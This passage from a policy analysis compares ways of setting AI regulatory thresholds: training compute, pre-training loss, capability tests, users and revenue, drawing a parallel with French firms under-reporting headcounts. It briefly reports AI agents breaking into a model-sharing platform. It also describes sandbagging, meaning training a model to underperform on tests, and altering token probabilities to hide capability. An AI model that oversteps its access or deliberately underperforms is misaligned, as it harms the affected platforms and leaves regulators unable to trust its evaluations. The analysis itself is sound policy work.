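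Labor law converts part-time staff into full-time equivalents and leaves out apprentices. On their tax returns, companies instead report the average number of people employed at the end of each quarter, whatever their hours. A company with 40 full-time and 16 half-time employees therefore has 56 employees on its tax return but 48 under labor law. In 2015, a company had to have a works council once its labor-law number had reached 50 in any 12 of the previous 36 months. Employees usually couldn't check this, because they would have needed the details of everyone's contract.

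Tax returns show that 1,213 companies reported 49 employees in 2018 and only 537 reported 50, the threshold, according to Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*. Many economists took this kind of pattern as evidence that companies refuse to grow. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used such data to estimate what the rules cost the economy, and later put the cost at 3.4% of GDP. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the same distortion and found that the rules were equivalent to a one-time cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%.

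Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, tested whether companies that reported 49 employees were really that small. When they recalculated each company's size from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, the spike at 49 disappeared.

The share of companies that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. The errors also tended to be just large enough to keep a company below the threshold, which honest mistakes would not explain. Reporting one employee too few became much more common at a true size of 50, reporting two too few at 51, and so on.

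Companies risked little by reporting false headcounts on their tax returns, since the tax authorities neither used nor checked them. But these headcounts were often the only public information about a company's size, so a trade union looking for companies without a works council would rely on them. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported size passed 49, but barely changed at a true full-time equivalent size of 50. Companies that under-reported also grew about as fast as the others, so the threshold doesn't seem to have held them back much.

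Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sharp spike in payroll data either, but they found about 4,400 more companies with 30 to 49 employees than a smooth size distribution would predict. Some companies may therefore stop growing well before they reach 50. This estimate depends on how company sizes would be distributed without the threshold, which nobody can observe. The researchers also looked for signs that companies stayed small by splitting into subsidiaries, replacing staff with machines or using more apprentices and interns, and found none. On the available evidence, most of the bunching comes from false reporting, though the threshold perhaps has a modest effect on growth.

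A 2019 law known as PACTE tried to make the rules simpler and less abrupt. According to Ucanss, an association of French social security bodies, it harmonised how companies count staff from January 2020. The law grouped most duties at 11, 50 and 250 employees and based the count on payroll declarations. Under the new rule, which Soulier Avocats quotes, a company crosses a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it. One full year below the threshold restarts the five-year count.

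The harmonisation left out works councils and union representatives, which, according to Mikayelyan and colleagues, still depend on the older labor-law count and are among the duties that employers most want to avoid. Tax returns showed 39% as many companies with 50 or 51 employees as with 48 or 49 in 2016, and 52% as many in 2022. But the ratio began rising in 2018, before the new rules took effect. Social security agencies began sending companies an official count of their staff that same year, which may have discouraged false reporting. A company that first reached 50 employees in 2020 could not complete five years before the end of 2024, so data up to 2022 can't show the law's full effect.

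Some French senators would rather raise the threshold from 50 to 100 employees. Their *Proposition de loi tendant à relever de 50 à 100 salariés* would do this and require the government to evaluate the 2019 reform.

If AI developers declared many models at 9×10^24 FLOP and few at 1.1×10^25, regulators, like the economists, would not know whether developers were limiting their training compute or underreporting it. Only a second source, such as records from cloud companies, could show which was happening. This pattern would be much harder to detect statistically than the one in France, because only a few dozen models are near 10^25 FLOP, while thousands of French companies are near the headcount threshold. False reporting is also riskier for AI developers, since the Commission can impose large fines.

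The five-year rule would not work for training compute. Waiting makes sense for headcounts because a company may reach 50 employees for one busy season and then shrink again, but cumulative training compute never falls.

### How the repairs compare

The five cases led to five kinds of repair, some of which appear in more than one field.

| Repair | Effect in the original field | Counterpart for training compute |
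|---|---|---|
| A standard procedure | The new car test cut the gap from 37% to 8%, but the gap has grown since | Fixed rules for recomputation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning |
| An independent check | On-board monitors revealed the true emissions of plug-in hybrids | Chip logs and cloud records that the regulator can inspect |
| A shared test case | Joint measurements of nuclear tests led to ratification; the banks' exercise identified outliers | Several developers calculating the total for one documented run |
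| A floor | Limits how far banks' own models can reduce their requirements | A minimum total based on the chips' peak speed and hours |
| One definition across laws | Simplified French rules, but not for works councils | The same counting clause in the EU and the American states |

A standard procedure is the cheapest of these and would remove many of the disagreements about what to count, but companies adapt to it. Carmakers adapted even though a car changes little from year to year and the test covers the whole vehicle. AI developers change their methods far more often, so a counting rule written for pre-training and fine-tuning can miss a new stage of training within a year or two. Any change to the procedure also changes the meaning of the threshold. If the Commission stopped counting discarded samples, for example, a threshold of 10^25 would cover fewer models, and the Commission would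 have to decide whether to lower it.

Using one definition across laws would solve a narrower problem by letting a developer keep one set of records, even if the thresholds stayed at 10^25 and 10^26. The American states already share a counting clause, so the remaining differences are mostly between them and the EU. The Commission could start with its own guidelines, which use one meaning of training compute for 10^23 and a broader one for 10^25. The French reform suggests that partial harmonisation may leave out the duty in dispute. A common definition also would not have stopped French companies from reporting 49 employees on a form that nobody checked.

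Shared test cases offer the most benefit for the effort in AI. The records of one training run, real or invented, would be enough for an exercise like the Basel Committee's, and no developer would have to reveal its own secrets. If most developers disagreed about how to count rollouts or a teacher model's predictions, the regulator would know which rule to clarify. But such an exercise can only test how developers interpret the records they receive, so it can't reveal a cluster that a developer left out of its own records.

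The output floor is harder to copy. A regulator could require the declared total to be at least a fixed share of what the chips could have done at peak speed. In the earlier example, the developer split 12 million H100 hours equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and its true total of 8.5×10^24 FLOP was 20% of the peak. A floor at 25% would raise this total to 1.07×10^25 and push an honest developer over the European threshold. A floor at 15% would not affect that developer, but it would catch only implausibly low totals, which a regulator could find by asking about them. Banks have standard risk weights that supervisors consider reasonable in their own right. Utilisation has no comparable standard because its normal value depends so much on the stage of training.

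Independent checks did the most to establish the true numbers. French payroll records, on-board fuel monitors and instruments close to a nuclear explosion all gave officials or researchers figures that the original declaration or estimate could not easily distort. Each source covered many cases, and someone other than the regulated party could read or certify it. Carmakers build the on-board monitors themselves but must demonstrate their accuracy before a car model goes on sale. Training compute has no such source so far. Training logs are private files in whatever format the developer chose, and no authority certifies the counters on the chips for this purpose. Cloud companies' billing records come closest to French payroll data, because the companies keep them for other reasons and would lose money by understating them, but these records show only chip hours, and only for rented chips.

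## Ways to define thresholds with less ambiguity

Better records can show which operations a developer's chips performed, but regulators still have to decide which of those operations count and how many should trigger extra duties. Some proposals keep training compute and define it more precisely. Others replace it or combine it with another quantity, such as a test score or a company's revenue.

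### Worked examples and inclusion by default

The least disruptive proposal is a technical standard for counting training compute. The JRC study found no standard method that works across different model designs, so it drafted one based on the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. Ideally, the study would also have providers write out a formula for each phase of training, so that regulators could check the formulas line by line.

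An official standard could include worked examples for cases that the European Commission's guidelines leave open, such as two copies of one pre-trained model that a developer then trains for different purposes. To settle this case, the Commission would only have to choose an answer and publish the arithmetic, without any new research.

Examples can't cover techniques invented after the Commission wrote them, and the JRC study predicts that new techniques will appear within a year. The study therefore also recommends "inclusion by default", a general rule that counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies.

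The study's two-question rule covers less than its name suggests. Suppose a developer uses 2×10^24 FLOP to have AI agents write practice tasks for a new model's reinforcement learning. The rule would exclude that compute because writing the tasks doesn't update the new model or depend on its current state. The Commission's broader rule for the 10^25 threshold would apparently include it, unless the tasks are publicly accessible.

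A stricter default would count all the computation the chips did for a project. According to the JRC study, hardware records can't separate two processes that share a chip, so a provider might need separate chips for counted and uncounted work. This is a practical reason to prefer few exclusions.

Strict inclusion would end most disputes about whether to count practice attempts and teacher models, but it would create a new one about how to count compute shared by several models. Suppose a developer spends 4×10^24 FLOP on a private dataset and uses it for three models, each trained with 7×10^24. If the dataset's full compute counts toward each model, each totals 1.1×10^25 FLOP and exceeds the European threshold. If the developer divides that compute equally among the models, each totals 8.3×10^24 and stays below it.

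### Whether to raise the European threshold to 10^26

The JRC study recommends raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because of limited staff. It says that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and that each assessment could take a lot of expert time. It adds that a low threshold could keep small developers and research institutions out of the market. However, it also says that 10^25 FLOP may be reasonable, depending on what regulators want to achieve.

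Someone might want to raise the current threshold because it still covers models that newer ones have overtaken, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The staffing argument is weaker, because the AI Act makes providers evaluate their own models, and the Commission can choose which ones to examine closely.

The best evidence against raising the threshold comes from Anthropic, although its comments concern American rules and don't address the JRC study. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. He said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform, outside regulation.

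Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 for large developers would probably bring more Claude models under regulation. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving.

### How many models each threshold would cover

The dispute depends partly on how many models will exceed each threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number up to 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts it up to 2030.

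| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Cumulative number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRC study | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306, median 165 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148, median 81 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 to 80, median about 30 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 to 528, median 235 |

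Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI's ranges run from a scenario where investment stalls to one where it booms. The JRC study's range covers three dates and runs from the lowest to the highest point of two projected curves, so much of its width comes from combining different dates and methods.

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Total compute limits how many large models developers can train.

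This limit makes the top of the JRC study's range look implausible. Kumar and Manning put the training compute of all notable models in 2023 at 1.35×10^26 FLOP. If that grew 4.1-fold a year, the total for 2023 through 2026 would be about 1.2×10^28 FLOP. Training 2,007 models above the threshold would take at least 2×10^28 FLOP.

All three forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so they share its errors. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of the estimates in such databases are too high, which would inflate the counts of models above 10^26. On the other hand, the database leaves out many less prominent models, and Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built from it as one model. Kumar and Manning also leave out models that companies make by modifying someone else's.

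By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028, from 165 to 81. That is still far more than the 10 to 20 models that the JRC study recommends regulators focus on, so they would soon need to raise the threshold again.

### Thresholds that move

The JRC study suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year. Each review would consider how many models exceed it, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. In a later chapter, the study leans toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster but would make the rules less predictable. The study also suggests that regulators publish the range in which they expect the threshold to move, since training often takes two to six months.

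The reviewers would first need to know what the threshold is for. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in August 2025 and kept pace with this growth would have reached between 6×10^25 and 9×10^25 FLOP by December 2026. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would instead have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, it would have fallen to about 3×10^24 FLOP over the same period. Reviewers told only to keep the threshold up to date could follow either rule, and after 16 months the results would differ by a factor of 20 to 30.

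A regulator could also define the threshold as a fixed fraction of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That is close to the JRC study's target, and the number stays stable without revising the threshold.

Under a relative threshold, every developer's duties depend on a number that one company may keep secret. Nesov lowered his guess for the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 3.0×10^26 to 7.3×10^25 FLOP after the company's disclosure. If regulators had treated Opus 4 as the largest run and set the threshold at a tenth of that run's compute, his correction alone would have lowered the threshold from 3.0×10^25 to 7.3×10^24 FLOP. The JRC study also warns that leading developers could time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

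### Adjusting for better algorithms

Regulators could instead leave the threshold alone and adjust each model's total. "Effective compute" multiplies the operations a developer used by the efficiency of its methods:

C_effective = E × C,

where E is how many times more compute a reference method would need to reach the same result. If the reference is an ordinary dense model, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP and an E of 7 has an effective total of 1.4×10^25 FLOP. This would remove much of the advantage that sparse models have under a fixed threshold.

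E is hard to measure because someone has to train models with both methods and compare them, which the JRC study calls prohibitively expensive at the largest scales. E also depends on which measure of performance is used. In the Ant Group experiment, it was about 7 for training loss but would have been lower for hard reasoning tasks. If a regulator judged E to be 3 instead of 7, the effective total in the example would be only 6×10^24 FLOP.

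The study suggests that authorities fund targeted experiments of this kind. The experiments could show roughly how fast typical methods improve, but a developer's best methods are usually secret. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids estimating E for each model, but then the law also covers old models trained inefficiently. The study suggests that regulators might need to exclude these by their date of development.

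### Limits based on pre-training loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that reflects better algorithms directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pre-training. He had voluntary limits in mind, to slow development until safety methods catch up, but a law could use the same quantity. The loss is

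L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.90 means a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two or three equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluator METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects important new capabilities when the loss reaches around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree not to go below certain losses until they reach specific safety milestones.

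A loss limit would depend only on the resulting model, so it would avoid many disputes over how to count 4-bit operations, inactive experts or the generation of synthetic data.

But loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's range.

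Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard. Choosing the test text is a less technical problem. A test based on computer code would favour developers who train mostly on code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set.

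More seriously, pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected in December. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. A Chinese column, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), gives figures for two more models.

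| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. More broadly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's data that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

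Developers could also raise a model's loss to make the model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives any token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, even though the model is nearly as useful as before. A smaller change could escape notice more easily. If a model gave one token in every hundred a probability of two in a billion, its loss would rise from 0.69 to almost 0.9.

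Auditors who can read the training code and data might catch such tricks, but legitimate changes in training could look similar. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit with an independent referee, as one measure among several. They are more worried that developers would keep inventing better algorithms while the limit applied, then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

### Capability tests

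Regulators could also base thresholds on tests of what a finished model can do. Test results reflect reinforcement learning, better data and better algorithms, and nobody has to trace the model's history. But developers can't run these tests before training, so a capability threshold can't warn regulators as early as a compute threshold can.

The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt. If it gets five independent attempts and only one has to succeed, its expected score is 83%. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, got a score of 73.0 for the model on a programming test, while Cursor got 65.1 on the same test. A threshold of 70 would have covered the model only by Moonshot's score.

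A low score can mean that the tester didn't find the right prompts for the model, or that someone trained it to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The JRC study recommends setting fixed rules for prompts and timing, and combining varied tests into one score. Combining tests makes the score less dependent on any one of them, but a developer could still hold back the model's abilities on all of them. A regulator would also have to verify that the tested model is the one the company sells.

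### Users, revenue and research spending

Annex XIII of the AI Act already lets the Commission consider how many people and businesses use a model. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. User counts can reveal risks that training compute doesn't, since a mediocre model with millions of users can still cause widespread harm.

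User counts are clearest for a service with accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies without registering. A single business customer may also serve millions of its own users. Someone using Cursor's Composer 2 is indirectly using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but may not appear in Moonshot's count. A dangerous model could also cause harm before it had many users.

The American states reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easier to audit than training compute, and the threshold spares small companies these duties. But revenue is a weak indicator of a model's risk, and a young company could spend billions of investors' dollars on training before it earns anything.

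Whether a developer meets a revenue threshold also depends on who owns it. The states add the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer can't escape the threshold by moving its training into a subsidiary. An acquisition can therefore change a developer's duties without any change to its models. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue would put Cursor above $500 million regardless of Cursor's own sales. The rule is harder to apply to a joint venture owned equally by two companies, because it may be unclear whether either one controls it.

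A threshold based on research spending or research compute would cover companies with little revenue. It would also avoid the question of what counts as one model. If a company trains eight models with 5×10^24 FLOP each, none exceeds the European threshold, but the company has used 4×10^25 FLOP in total.

It is hard to decide which spending counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem in a proposal to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest definition would count all of a company's work. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and outside access to models, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Companies would have an incentive to relabel work that counts toward the limit as work that doesn't.

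Limits on the cost of training one model have similar problems. The JRC study notes that accountants would have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments. Computing also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same budget would buy about 2.5 times as many operations after three years.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and still defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training, but not a test score or a user count. If the regulator can then remove harmless models and add dangerous ones, the threshold only has to be roughly right. The researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones. The JRC study replies that the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so it doesn't have to lower the threshold whenever a small model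 turns out to be dangerous.

A threshold used as a filter can tolerate a 30% error, but some counting mistakes are too large. Using total instead of active parameters multiplies the training compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by 18. A regulator that had to correct errors of that size model by model would get little help from the threshold.

The argument also requires a regulator that can correct the result, and the American laws don't provide one. The same counting mistake therefore matters more in those states than in the EU, and a power to designate individual models might help them more than a more exact definition of training compute.

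The Commission can't designate a dangerous model until it learns about the model, and providers don't have to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But it can request the training compute figure that providers of general-purpose models must generally document, even for models well below that threshold. Many open-source providers are exempt from this documentation requirement, though outsiders can test their models directly.
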